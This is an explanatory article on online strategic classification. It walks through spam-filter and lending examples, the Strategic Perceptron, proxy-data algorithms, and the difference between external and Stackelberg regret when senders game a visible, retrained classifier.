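# Online Learning of a Classifier Whose Current Version Attackers Can See

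## What does it mean to retrain a classifier while people are gaming it?

A classifier is a rule that takes a description of something and returns a category. A mail filter takes the features of a message (its words, its links, the record of the address it came from) and returns "spam" or "not spam". A lender's rule takes a credit history and returns "approve" or "refuse". Machine-learning programs find such rules from past examples whose correct category, called the true label, is already known. Online strategic classification is the part of learning theory that studies a classifier whose operator keeps retraining it during use, while the people subject to its decisions look at the current version and adjust what they submit. Their adjusted submissions then become examples for the next round of training.

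Most machine learning relies on new cases resembling old ones. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) shows how this assumption can fail, using the example of a school that selects its pupils by computer. The number of books in a household correlates with success at school, but if the school selects on it, parents who learn of the rule can cheaply buy books that nobody will read. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming and trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation from financial policy that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. Gaming differs from ordinary drift, in which the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that methods built for drift let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

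### One round, step by step

Call the classifier with the parameters in force at a given moment a version; it lasts until the next update replaces it. The interaction then runs in rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The learner, meaning whoever operates the classifier together with the training program, puts a version in force.
2. A sender arrives with an input. The input has true features and a true label, and the learner sees neither.
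3. The sender looks at the version in force and, if it helps him, changes his features. He can change them only so far, and the change leaves the true label as it was.
4. He sends the changed features, and the version in force accepts or rejects them.
5. The learner sees the changed features and the true label, counts a loss if the decision was wrong, and updates the classifier.

*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) describes the exchange in nearly these terms for a spam filter, and *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) still uses the same basic sequence. The change in step 3 is called a manipulation, and the limit on it is called the sender's reach. A change counts as manipulation only if it leaves the true label the same. This condition is easy to apply to spam, because a spammer gains nothing by rewriting his advertisement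 until it really is an innocent letter. It is harder to apply in lending. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) contrasts an applicant who opens extra credit cards to raise his score with one who pays off his debts and becomes a better risk. Only opening the credit cards counts as manipulation here.

Strategic online classification differs from the ordinary kind in the order in which information is revealed. In the standard protocol, as *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) describes it, an adversary shows the learner an input, the learner predicts a label, and the adversary reveals the true one. However hostile the adversary is, the learner sees the input before predicting. In the strategic protocol, the learner must commit to a classification rule before it receives the input, which is partly a response to that rule.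 The learner also can't look up what honest inputs would have been. Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) note in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* that the online theory does not assume a fixed population behind the senders, so there is no useful stock of unmanipulated data to fall back on.

Steps 3 and 5 are idealised. Step 3 supposes that the sender knows the current version exactly. Early work on spam made the same assumption, which Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called unrealistic, studying instead how an attacker can learn enough about a filter to get past it. Podimata agrees that people seldom have full information, but defends the assumption as a way of finding out what is possible in the worst case. Hardt and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, because details of a classifier leak and an outsider can often work them out by watching which inputs get through.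 Step 5 is idealised because true labels do not always arrive. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter, whose users give feedback only on the mail that reaches their inbox. If the filter wrongly blocks a message, the learner may well never receive the correct label.

### What the sender does with what he sees

Step 3 needs some account of which manipulation the sender will choose. Hardt and colleagues supply one with two players, whom they name Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, with $f = +1$ for "accept" and $f = -1$ for "reject". Contestant has true features $x$ and may send any other features $z$ at a cost $c(x,z)$. He picks the $z$ that maximises

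$$f(z) - c(x,z),$$

and this choice is his best response. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 on this scale, so if staying put costs nothing his behaviour is simple. If the classifier accepts $x$, he sends $x$. Otherwise he finds the cheapest acceptable $z$, and moves there if the move costs less than 2. Reach, on this account, is the point at which the price of moving eats up the gain. Jury's payoff is the probability that the decision on $z$ agrees with the true label of $x$.

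In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other replies to what it sees. Here the learner goes first. If it knows the sender's costs, it can work out the sender's reply to each classifier it might publish, and publish the one that does best after the reply. Whether it can compute this in reasonable time depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal method for costs of a simple kind, roughly those where each set of features has its own fixed cost, whatever features the sender started with. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still starts from the game of Jury and Contestant, and that hardness result, when it discusses strategic classification.

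### A filter with a single threshold

Suppose, for example, that a filter computes one trust score for each message and accepts it if the score is at least some threshold $\theta$. Genuine senders have true scores of 7 or more, and spammers have true scores of 5 or less. Every sender can raise a score by up to the same reach $r$, and any sender who can get to the threshold, even barely, does so. If nobody manipulates scores, any threshold above 5 and up to 7 classifies every message correctly, and 6 is the natural choice.

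Now let the senders respond. The most dangerous spammer starts at 5 and can get as far as $5 + r$, so the threshold must lie above that to keep him out. The least trusted genuine sender starts at 7 and can get as far as $7 + r$, so the threshold must not lie above that if he is to get in. Every other sender is an easier case than one of these two. The thresholds free of mistakes are therefore exactly those with

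$$5 + r < \theta \le 7 + r.$$

With a reach of 1.5, the perfect filters have thresholds above 6.5 and up to 8.5; with a reach of 2.5, above 7.5 and up to 9.5. The range is 2 wide whatever the reach, so manipulation moves the perfect filters up the scale without making them scarcer. The earlier threshold of 6 is no longer perfect because, at a reach of 1.5 for example, every spammer with a true score of 4.5 or more can rewrite his message to score exactly 6 and get through.

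A filter that makes no mistakes may still require genuine senders to manipulate their scores. With a threshold of 8 and a reach of 1.5, the filter makes no mistakes only because the genuine sender with a true score of 7 raises it by 1. Any threshold above 7 makes some genuine senders manipulate. When the reach is 1.5, the learner can avoid this by choosing a threshold above 6.5 and no higher than 7. When the reach is 2.5, it can't, because every threshold that makes no mistakes is above 7.5. Braverman and Garg, in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), describe the same effect in a test with a natural pass mark of 50, where fully qualified people have to make an extra effort to pass because the examiner is guarding against unqualified people.

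Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, thought this outcome undesirable enough to build their model differently. In their version only the spammers manipulate, and genuine senders send what they have. For mail this seems closer to life, since most people writing to a colleague have no idea that there is a score. It also makes the learner's problem a good deal harder in the example, because the upper limit on the threshold drops from $7 + r$ back to 7:

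| Reach | Flawless thresholds if everyone manipulates | Flawless thresholds if only spammers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 5, up to 7 | above 5, up to 7 |
| 1.5 | above 6.5, up to 8.5 | above 6.5, up to 7 |
| 2.5 | above 7.5, up to 9.5 | none |

The learner in this example also gets little information about the messages' true scores. With the threshold at 8 and a reach of 1.5, genuine messages with true scores anywhere from 7 to 8 all arrive with a score of exactly 8, so the learner cannot tell what each one's true score was.

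### Who is sending, and what for

Chen and colleagues describe the people who deal with classifiers as strategic, rather than stochastic or adversarial. A stochastic sender draws his input from a fixed distribution, regardless of the filter. A strategic sender wants his own message accepted and does not care how often the filter errs on other people's. An adversarial sender wants the filter to make errors.

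A spammer acts the same way whether he wants his mail read or wants the filter to fail, because spam in the inbox achieves both. The two motives lead to different behavior only for genuine mail. At a threshold of 8 and a reach of 1.5, a genuine sender at 7 who wants to be read raises his score, and the filter correctly accepts the message. A saboteur with the same message would leave it at 7 so that the filter wrongly rejects it. A learner that plans for saboteurs must therefore accept the results in the right-hand column of the table, and at a reach of 2.5 no threshold avoids every error. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, argue more generally that a fraudster's wish to profit from stolen account details is not the exact opposite of a mail provider's wish to catch spam without false alarms, and that a learner that assumes it is will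 often be too pessimistic.

Online learning theory often combines adversarial and self-interested behavior in one model. In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, an adversary chooses which sender appears in each round, possibly in the worst possible order, and that sender then acts purely in his own interest. The adversary is included so that the guarantees hold for any sequence of senders. It is not an assumption about anyone's motives.

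Evasion is manipulating an input to get it past the current version of the classifier, while poisoning is sending inputs to change what the classifier learns. Suppose the reach is 2.5 and the threshold is 8, and a spammer raises a message's score from 5 to 7.5, knowing the filter will still reject it. If he hopes the learner will respond by raising the threshold until it blocks genuine mail, he is poisoning. If the classifier is never retrained, the two are easy to distinguish because evasion leaves the model unchanged. With retraining, an evasive message also enters the training data and can shift the next version, even if its sender didn't intend that. The sender's purpose still distinguishes poisoning from evasion. Chen and colleagues assume myopic senders, who care only about the decision on their present input and so have no reason to poison.

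### How to score the learner

A loss is the penalty for a decision. The simplest kind is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the total loss is the number of mistakes. Dong and colleagues use two smoother kinds, logistic loss and hinge loss, which also depend on how far the score fell on the wrong side of the line.

Online learning means learning with no separate training phase: the learner decides, gets feedback, updates and decides again, and the theory need not assume that the inputs come from any fixed source. Without such an assumption nobody can promise a low error rate, since the inputs might be impossible to classify. What the theory can do is compare. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single classifier chosen with hindsight. In the threshold example that best classifier makes no mistakes, so regret and the number of mistakes are the same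 thing; Ahmadi and colleagues call such a sequence of senders realisable. (When senders respond to the classifier there is a complication, because a different classifier would have drawn different inputs.)

Orabona introduces regret with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. The player cannot model the adversary, who may change his habits at any time. If the player always guesses the average of all past numbers, the regret after $T$ rounds stays below $4 + 4\ln T$, even if the adversary picks each number after seeing the guess. This bound is about 32 after a thousand rounds and about 59 after a million, so the bound per round falls from roughly 0.03 to 0.00006. Regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds is called sublinear, and regret per round then tends to zero. In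 ordinary online classification, the best achievable regret usually grows faster than in the guessing game but is still sublinear. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* puts its growth at the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times the regret.

Orabona's result shows that learning is not hopeless just because the opponent sees the learner's move before making his own.

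### Where the model came from

The field grew out of spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues modeled a spammer who gained 20 units for each spam message that got through and lost 1 unit for each innocent-looking word he added to it. They tested a standard filter of the time, which adds up the evidence word by word, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of their three penalties for blocking genuine mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages when the spammer did nothing and all 481 when he added the best words. A filter that computed the spammer's best move and adjusted for it missed 93. The conditions were generous, since each side knew the other's gains and losses exactly, the training mail was clean, and the spammer believed he was facing the ordinary filter. When the two sides took turns over many rounds in the same set-up, the filter's performance went up and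 down instead of settling.

Later papers, including those by Hardt and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, classify this work as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. That description fits poorly because the spammer was penalized for the words he used, and the filter's heaviest penalty was for blocking genuine mail, which gained the spammer nothing.

Brückner and Scheffer modeled the problem as a Stackelberg game with the learner as leader, because models in which both sides move at once fail if the attacker can probe the filter before writing his mail. They treated all senders, honest and dishonest, as a single player who shifts the whole distribution of messages. Hardt and colleagues let each person manipulate his own features, and gave the subject its current name, strategic classification. In both papers the game is played once, and the learner knows the senders'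 costs and has access to unmanipulated examples.

Dong and colleagues study a repeated game in which the learner sees neither the senders' true features nor their costs, which may differ from sender to sender, and has to learn from what they actually send. For a broad family of costs, they give an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret, where regret accounts for how senders would have responded to a different classifier. The result assumes that a spammer wants his message to score as well as possible and weighs a better score against the cost of getting it. Chen and colleagues study spammers who only want to pass. In that case, a tiny change in the threshold can flip the decision, and methods that rely on smoothness no longer apply.

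## How does someone who sees the current model exploit each update?

A sender who can see the current version knows its boundary, so he knows the smallest change that will get him across. If the effort a change takes grows with its distance, his easiest move is straight to the nearest point on the boundary.

The learner records whatever the sender submits, along with its true label. The next update then fits a new boundary to data that includes an input lying exactly on the old boundary, and the sender put it there only because that was where the boundary was. Once the new version is in use, the next sender measures his distance from its boundary. A learner that had started with a different version would have collected different data from the same people. The sender doesn't need to know how the learner retrains, or even that it does.

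### A learner that chases its spammer

In the trust-score filter example, genuine messages have true scores of 7 or more and spam has true scores of 5 or less. The learner has already seen an unmanipulated spam message at 5 and an unmanipulated genuine one at 7, and it starts with a threshold of 6. After each message, it follows the seemingly sensible rule of setting the threshold halfway between the highest spam score and the lowest genuine score in its record. One spammer keeps sending a message whose true score is 5.

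| Version | Threshold | Rise the spammer needs | Reach of 1.5 | Reach of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | gets in | gets in |
| 2 | 6.5 | 1.5 | gets in | gets in |
| 3 | 6.75 | 1.75 | blocked | gets in |
| 4 | 6.875 | 1.875 | (threshold stays at 6.75) | gets in |

With a reach of 1.5, the spammer gets two messages through before retraining stops him. He raises the first message's score to exactly 6, and retraining moves the threshold to 6.5, halfway between 6 and 7. He raises the second to exactly 6.5, which moves the threshold to 6.75, beyond his reach. Genuine senders don't have to do anything, since they all score at least 7.

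The updates never stop a spammer with a reach of 2.5. After $n$ successful messages the threshold is $7 - 2^{-n}$, which stays below 7, while the spammer can score up to 7.5. A threshold of 8 would stop him and still admit the genuine sender at 7, who can raise his own score by 1. Any spammer with a reach of 2 or more gets in every time, while one with a reach just below 2 gets only a few messages in (four with a reach of 1.9, seven with 1.99).

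Past mail gives no sign that the learner's method is flawed, because each new threshold separates it perfectly, with every spam score below the threshold and every genuine score above. An operator who tests each version on all the mail received so far will find no errors, but the next spam message will still get in. Nothing in that mail suggests a threshold of 8, because the genuine sender who scored 7 had no reason to show that he could score higher while the threshold was 7 or lower.

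Starting with a threshold of 8 would not help this learner. Suppose it has no past data and each sender can raise his score by up to 2.5. The genuine sender raises his score from 7 to 8. The spammer can't reach 8, so he leaves his score at 5. The learner then lowers the threshold to 6.5, halfway between the two scores. The old threshold classified both senders correctly, but the spammer can reach the new one and get through.

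### The Perceptron goes round in circles

The halfway rule is a toy, and one might hope that a serious learning algorithm would do better. The Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958, is the classic algorithm for learning a straight boundary one example at a time. It keeps a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and accepts an input $x$ if the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ is at least 0. All weights start at 0, and they change only after a mistake:

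$$w \leftarrow w + x \ \text{ after wrongly rejecting } x, \qquad w \leftarrow w - x \ \text{ after wrongly accepting } x.$$

Suppose no one manipulates the inputs, and some weights $w^*$ give every genuine input a sum of at least 1 and every spam input a sum of at most $-1$. Then every input is at least a distance $1/|w^*|$, called the margin, from the boundary of $w^*$. If the longest input has length $R$, the Perceptron makes at most $R^2|w^*|^2$ mistakes, regardless of how many inputs arrive or in what order.

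*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the guarantee no longer holds once senders respond to the current weights. Its example uses only two features and three senders, each with a reach of 0.5. The spammers are A at $(-1, 0)$ and C at $(-0.5, -1)$, and the genuine sender is B at $(0, -1)$. A arrives once, then B and C alternate.

1. A arrives. With all weights at 0 the Perceptron accepts everything, so it wrongly accepts A and subtracts his input. The weights become $(1, 0)$, which accept any input whose first feature is at least 0.
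2. B arrives, lies exactly on the boundary, and gets in, correctly.
3. C arrives, 0.5 short of the boundary. He moves to $(0, -1)$ and gets in. The Perceptron subtracts what it saw, and the weights become $(1, 1)$.
4. B comes back. The new boundary is about 0.71 away from him, which is out of reach, so he sends his true features and the Perceptron wrongly rejects him. It adds his input, and the weights go back to $(1, 0)$.

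Then C returns and step 3 repeats. Every decision from C's first visit onwards is wrong. If all three senders had sent their true features, the classifier would have made at most 21 mistakes, by the ordinary guarantee.

A perfect classifier exists even with the manipulation. The weights $(1, 0.5)$ put B about 0.45 from the boundary, so he can get in, and put A and C about 0.89 from it, so they can't. The Perceptron never learns these weights because C always presents exactly B's features. It subtracts $(0, -1)$ for C and adds $(0, -1)$ for B, and the two updates cancel.

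The boundary in this example has to pass through the origin, but Ahmadi and colleagues show that the Perceptron can also fail without that restriction. The usual way to remove it is to give every input an extra feature with the constant value 1, whose weight acts as an adjustable threshold. In their second example, which uses this feature, a genuine sender sits at 1, a spammer sits at 0.5, and the reach is again 0.5. Any threshold above 1 and up to 1.5 would classify both correctly, but the Perceptron alternates between a threshold of exactly 1, which the spammer reaches, and a classifier that rejects everybody.

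### Correcting for movement that nobody saw

Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm by changing both the decision and the update. Write $\alpha$ for the reach, which they first assume the learner knows. The repaired Perceptron accepts everyone until its first mistake, a period in which nobody has any reason to manipulate. From then on it accepts an input only if

$$\frac{w \cdot x}{|w|} \ge \alpha,$$

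so the boundary stands a full reach further out than before. A sender whose true position was on the accepting side of the old boundary can still get in. One who started on the rejecting side can't.

A useful side effect of this choice is that no input appears in the strip between the old boundary and the new one, because anyone whose true position lies there can move to the new boundary, and will. The suspicious inputs are those that land exactly on the new boundary. The direction they came from is known, but the distance they moved is not, and could be anything from zero to $\alpha$.

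The learner therefore guesses each input's true position before updating. If a spam input lands exactly on the boundary, the learner moves it back by the full distance $\alpha$ before subtracting it from the weights. It leaves genuine inputs where they are. Either guess may be wrong, but moving spam back too far makes it look more like spam, and leaving a genuine input too far forward makes it look more genuine. These errors are harmless as long as the angle between $w$ and $w^*$ is at most a right angle, because the corrected inputs then keep at least the margin of the true ones.

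The proof then follows the classical one. Each mistake raises $w \cdot w^*$ by at least 1 and raises $|w|^2$ by at most $(R+\alpha)^2$. After $M$ mistakes, $w \cdot w^*$ is at least $M$, while $|w|$ is at most $(R+\alpha)\sqrt{M}$. Since $w \cdot w^*$ cannot exceed $|w||w^*|$, it follows that

$$M \le (R+\alpha)^2 |w^*|^2.$$

In the three-sender example this comes to at most 44 mistakes, about twice the figure for honest senders. The repaired Perceptron actually makes only one, on A. After that mistake the weights are $(1,0)$, as before, but the boundary is now at 0.5. B can just reach it and C can't, so the Perceptron makes no more mistakes.

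The result rests on strong assumptions, some of which Ahmadi and colleagues relax. A learner that doesn't know the reach can search for it, which multiplies the bound by a logarithmic factor. An input from the strip that should be empty shows that the estimate is too high, and more mistakes than the bound allows show that it is too low. Senders may also differ in reach by up to half the margin. When the true boundary does not pass through the origin, the bound grows with the cube of $R|w^*|$ instead of the square.

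The repaired Perceptron still needs the assumption that some straight boundary separates the true features perfectly. In a counterexample without such a boundary, the reach is 5 and the first input is a spam message at $(4, 3)$, among the genuine messages. Four more inputs then repeat forever: genuine messages at $(3, 2)$ and $(3, -2)$, and spam at $(-1, -7)$ and $(-1, 7)$. A classifier that uses only the first feature misclassifies only the opening message, but the repaired Perceptron misclassifies all four of the others in every cycle.

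What goes wrong is the guess about distance. The opening message turns the weights to $(-4, -3)$, away from the true direction. The spam at $(-1, -7)$ then happens to lie exactly on the boundary without having moved at all. The learner moves it back by the full 5 anyway, to $(3, -4)$, which is on the genuine side. So the correction that protected the learner now feeds it false examples, and one bad input is enough to start this. (A sender could plant such an input deliberately, which would be poisoning.)

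### Wider margins and noisier data

Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, also use the corrected inputs, which they call proxy data. The Perceptron uses each input once and discards it, but their main algorithm stores every proxy point and, after each round, finds the boundary with the largest margin on all of them. Each mistake shrinks that margin by at least a fixed factor. Because the proxy points remain separable with at least the margin of the true features, the number of mistakes is finite, and they calculate an explicit limit. Their analysis also covers many more ways of measuring how hard a manipulation is, and boundaries that don't pass through the origin.

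The algorithms also differ in how often people have to manipulate their features. The repaired Perceptron can settle on a boundary that makes no mistakes but still requires some genuine senders to alter their features forever. With the largest-margin algorithm, only finitely many manipulations occur if the margin of the true features is greater than the reach. If the senders are also drawn at random from a fixed population, the boundary converges to the largest-margin one. In tests on data from a lending platform and on artificial data, the largest-margin algorithm generally made fewer mistakes and led to fewer manipulations than the Perceptron.

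The condition is demanding, as the trust-score filter shows. The filter's largest-margin threshold for true scores is 6, with a margin of 1 on each side. At a reach of 1.5, the algorithm would aim for a threshold of 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, and the genuine sender at 7 would have to manipulate his score every time he wrote. A threshold of 7 would spare him and still stop all the spam. Shen and colleagues also still assume that the learner knows the cost of manipulation and that the true features are perfectly separable.

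*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2025) does not assume that the data are perfectly separable. Existing methods for noisy data were of little use without changes, because they typically need most of the data to be clean, and here any sender may have manipulated their features. The paper's algorithm therefore learns only from rejected inputs. A sender who ends up rejected had nothing to gain by changing their features, so those features are true and the algorithm never has to estimate how much anyone changed theirs. It requests labels only in a narrow band on the rejecting side of the boundary, and changes its weights only when one of those inputs is labelled genuine.

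To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier's error on data with $d$ features, the algorithm needs about $d \ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, up to further logarithmic factors, and makes about as many extra mistakes. It tolerates inconsistent labels as long as their share is somewhat smaller than $\varepsilon$.

Balcan and Beyhaghi present this as resolving the problem of noise that Ahmadi and colleagues left open, but it does so only when the true features are independent random draws, spread evenly or nearly evenly through a ball around the origin. The even spread lets the algorithm ignore accepted inputs, because every input has a mirror image on the other side that carries the same information. A spammer who keeps sending the same message, as in the threshold chase, violates this assumption, and so do the four repeating inputs that defeat the repaired Perceptron.

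The algorithm also needs labels for inputs it has rejected, and a mail filter often doesn't have them. It is better suited to a setting such as hiring, if an expert can review some of the rejected applications.

### What the record leaves out

All these failures have the same cause. In ordinary online learning, once the learner has seen an input and its label, it can work out how any other classifier would have labeled that input, so it can score every alternative after every round. When senders respond to the current version, the learner can't do this, because a different version might have drawn a different input from the same person. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* describes a learner that sees only how people respond to the classifier it has deployed, and so may not know what loss another classifier would have incurred.

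In the threshold chase, recorded scores can mislead the learner. Suppose the reach is 2.5 and the learner has recorded spam at scores up to 6.75 and genuine mail at 7. A threshold of 7 would let the spammer in, because he would raise his score to 7. A threshold of 8 would keep him out and still admit the genuine sender, who would raise his score to 8. Yet judged by the recorded scores, 7 is flawless and 8 wrongly rejects the genuine message. Any method that relies on recorded scores to eliminate bad classifiers, including the well-known halving algorithm, can therefore fail by eliminating the perfect one.

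If the learner knows the reach, it still doesn't know the true features. With both, it could calculate how each sender would respond to any version. The learner can sometimes recover the true features. Balcan and Beyhaghi point out that if all true inputs lay on the surface of a ball, the learner could trace a manipulated input back along its direction of travel until it hit the surface. If inputs may also lie inside the ball, many starting points lead to the same manipulated input. If the learner doesn't know the reach either, it can't tell whether a mistake came from the boundary or from its estimate of the reach.

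A learner can see the true features by accepting everybody for a round, because then nobody has a reason to manipulate. In the filter example, one such round with the spammer and one with the genuine sender would reveal their true scores of 5 and 7. A learner that knew the reach to be 2.5 could then work out that the threshold must be above 7.5 and no higher than 9.5, and it could stop adjusting the threshold after accepting one spam message. The algorithms in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* accept everybody in randomly chosen rounds, and they let in any spam that arrives in those rounds.

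Rejecting everybody would also remove the reason to manipulate, but it would turn away genuine senders. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a single trial period of either kind at the start is not enough in general, because later senders may differ from the early ones.

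## What should the learner's record be compared with?

Regret compares the learner with the best single classifier in hindsight. When senders respond to the version in force, the single classifier could be judged either on the messages in the record or on the messages the same senders would have written if it had been in force all along. These give two different regrets, and a learner can do very well on one and badly on the other.

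### External and Stackelberg regret

Let $f_t$ be the version in force in round $t$ and $y_t$ the sender's true label. Write $z_t(f)$ for the features that this sender submits when $f$ is in force. The loss $\ell(f, z, y)$ is 1 if $f$ decides wrongly on features $z$ with true label $y$, and 0 otherwise. Over $T$ rounds, Chen and colleagues define external regret as

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_t, z_t(f_t), y_t) \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f, z_t(f_t), y_t)$$

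and Stackelberg regret as

$$R_{\text{St}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f_t, z_t(f_t), y_t) \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(f, z_t(f), y_t).$$

External regret and Stackelberg regret both start from the number of mistakes the learner made. They differ only in the last sum, where external regret has $z_t(f_t)$ and Stackelberg regret has $z_t(f)$.

External regret compares the learner's record with an odd counterfactual, in which the operator publishes $f_t$, waits while the sender tailors his message to it, and then secretly classifies the message with $f$ instead. Stackelberg regret uses a counterfactual in which the operator publishes $f$ in the first round and keeps it. The same people arrive in the same order, but they tailor their messages to $f$.

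Dong and colleagues introduced the term "Stackelberg regret" to classification, and noted that the same quantity had already appeared in work on security games, where a defender commits to a plan and attackers respond. The name fits because the comparison classifier is the learner's best choice in a Stackelberg game played once against all the senders. Podimata gives Stackelberg regret as the learner's goal in the online setting, and *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* still uses it, averaged over the learner's random choices.

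In the trust-score filter, external regret and Stackelberg regret can differ by half the number of rounds. Suppose the reach is 2.5, the threshold stays at 7, and a spammer with a true score of 5 alternates with a genuine sender at 7. The spammer raises his score to 7 and gets in every time, so the filter is wrong in half of all rounds. Every message in the record now has a score of exactly 7, and half of them are spam, so every other threshold is also wrong on at least half the record and external regret is zero. Stackelberg regret is $T/2$, because a threshold of 8 would have made no mistakes: the genuine sender could have raised his score to 8, but the spammer could have reached only 7.5.

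In this example, a learner could have kept both regrets at zero by using a threshold of 8. Chen and colleagues prove that this isn't always possible.

### An example in which the two conflict

The example has two features and a reach of 0.1, and the learner may use only two classifiers. Classifier $h$ accepts an input if $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and $h'$ accepts it if $0.5x_1 - x_2 + 0.25 \ge 0$. In each round, the sender is drawn at random from four kinds.

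| Sender | True features | Share | $h$ in force | $h'$ in force | $h$ on replies to $h'$ | $h'$ on replies to $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam P | (0.4, 0.5) | 5% | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Spam Q | (0.6, 0.6) | 15% | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Genuine R | (0.8, 0.9) | 5% | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Genuine S | (0.65, 0.3) | 75% | right | right | wrong | right |
| Error rate | | | 20% | 25% | 90% | 5% |

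The columns headed "in force" give the learner's real error rates, which are lower for $h$. The last two columns give the error rates it would calculate from the record, which are far too low for $h'$ and far too high for $h$. Classifier $h'$ seems to err on only 5% of inputs because P and Q, who could both get past it, have no reason to cross its boundary while $h$ is in force. Classifier $h$ seems to err on 90%, mostly because of S, who starts about 0.035 outside its boundary. He would cross that boundary if $h$ were in force, but he doesn't move when $h'$ is in force because it accepts him where he is.

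Now suppose the learner uses $h'$ in $k$ of the $T$ rounds and $h$ in the other $T - k$. On average it makes

$$0.2(T-k) + 0.25k = 0.2T + 0.05k$$

mistakes. The best fixed classifier for Stackelberg regret is $h$, with $0.2T$ mistakes, which leaves

$$R_{\text{St}} = 0.05k.$$

For external regret, both classifiers have to face the recorded inputs, of which $T-k$ are replies to $h$ and $k$ are replies to $h'$. Classifier $h$ would make $0.2(T-k) + 0.9k$ mistakes on them and $h'$ would make $0.05(T-k) + 0.25k$. The total for $h'$ is smaller whatever $k$ is, so

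$$R_{\text{ext}} = 0.2(T-k) + 0.25k - 0.05(T-k) - 0.25k = 0.15(T-k).$$

The theorem follows from these two lines. Stackelberg regret is sublinear only if $k$ is, so the learner must play $h$ in almost every round, which makes external regret about $0.15T$. External regret is sublinear only if the learner plays $h'$ in almost every round, which makes Stackelberg regret about $0.05T$. Mixing the two classifiers doesn't help, since an even split makes both regrets linear. Over a thousand rounds, a learner that always uses $h$ makes about 200 mistakes and has an external regret of 150, while one that always uses $h'$ makes about 250 mistakes and has an external regret of zero.

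### How a no-regret learner ends up with the worse classifier

A standard no-regret learner counts the mistakes each classifier would have made on the recorded inputs and moves towards the classifier with the fewest. Suppose it begins with $h$. The record soon shows an error rate of 20% for $h$ and 5% for $h'$, so the learner switches to $h'$. The actual error rate then rises to 25%. But $h$ would have erred on 90% of the new inputs, so the learner does not switch back. Its external regret hardly grows from then on, and $h'$ will continue to have the fewest counted mistakes as more data of the same kind comes in.

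The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated version. Two players who both minimise external regret end up defecting and get an average payoff of 0.2 each. If both instead play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move, they get 0.6 each, but their external regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Classifier $h'$ is like defecting, since it does better than $h$ against any fixed set of replies but worse once the replies adjust.

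The theorem is a worst-case result, and the restriction to two classifiers matters a lot. If the learner could use any straight boundary, it could accept an input whenever $x_1 - 0.25x_2 \ge 0.56$. This rule makes no mistakes on the four senders even after they manipulate, so both regrets would be zero. More generally, the two regrets can conflict only if even the best available classifier keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. External regret can't exceed the learner's number of mistakes, so a learner that makes few mistakes has little regret of either kind. Real filters keep making mistakes, so the conflict is possible for them.

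Chen and colleagues show that Stackelberg regret never exceeds external regret if each sender's best response to a classifier is always the one that maximizes that classifier's loss. The spam filter of Dong and colleagues meets this condition if the loss counts mistakes and every spammer gets through whenever he can. Getting through is the worst a spammer can do to the filter, and genuine senders submit the same features whatever the filter is. In this setting, an operator who achieves low external regret also has low Stackelberg regret.

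High external regret is then less informative. Suppose the senders alternate as before, with a reach of 2.5, but only the spammer manipulates. Every threshold is wrong in at least half the rounds, because any threshold that admits the genuine sender at 7 also admits the spammer. A filter fixed at 6.9 is therefore as good as any, and its Stackelberg regret is zero. But the record shows spam at 6.9 and genuine mail at 7, which a threshold of 7 separates perfectly. External regret is therefore $T/2$, even though the operator could not have avoided those mistakes.

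When best responses always hurt the learner least, the inequality reverses, and external regret is the smaller of the two. Most applications with manipulation on both sides fall in between, and in those one can infer little about either regret from the other.

### Opponents who remember

So far each sender has responded only to the version in force. Some opponents also react to earlier versions, and then even the question of what a different classifier would have faced today depends on what the learner did last week. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the loss in round $t$ depend on the learner's whole history of choices. Written for classifiers, the loss is $L_t(f_1, \dots, f_t)$, and policy regret is

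$$R_{\text{pol}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(f_1, \dots, f_t) \;-\; \min_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(f, \dots, f),$$

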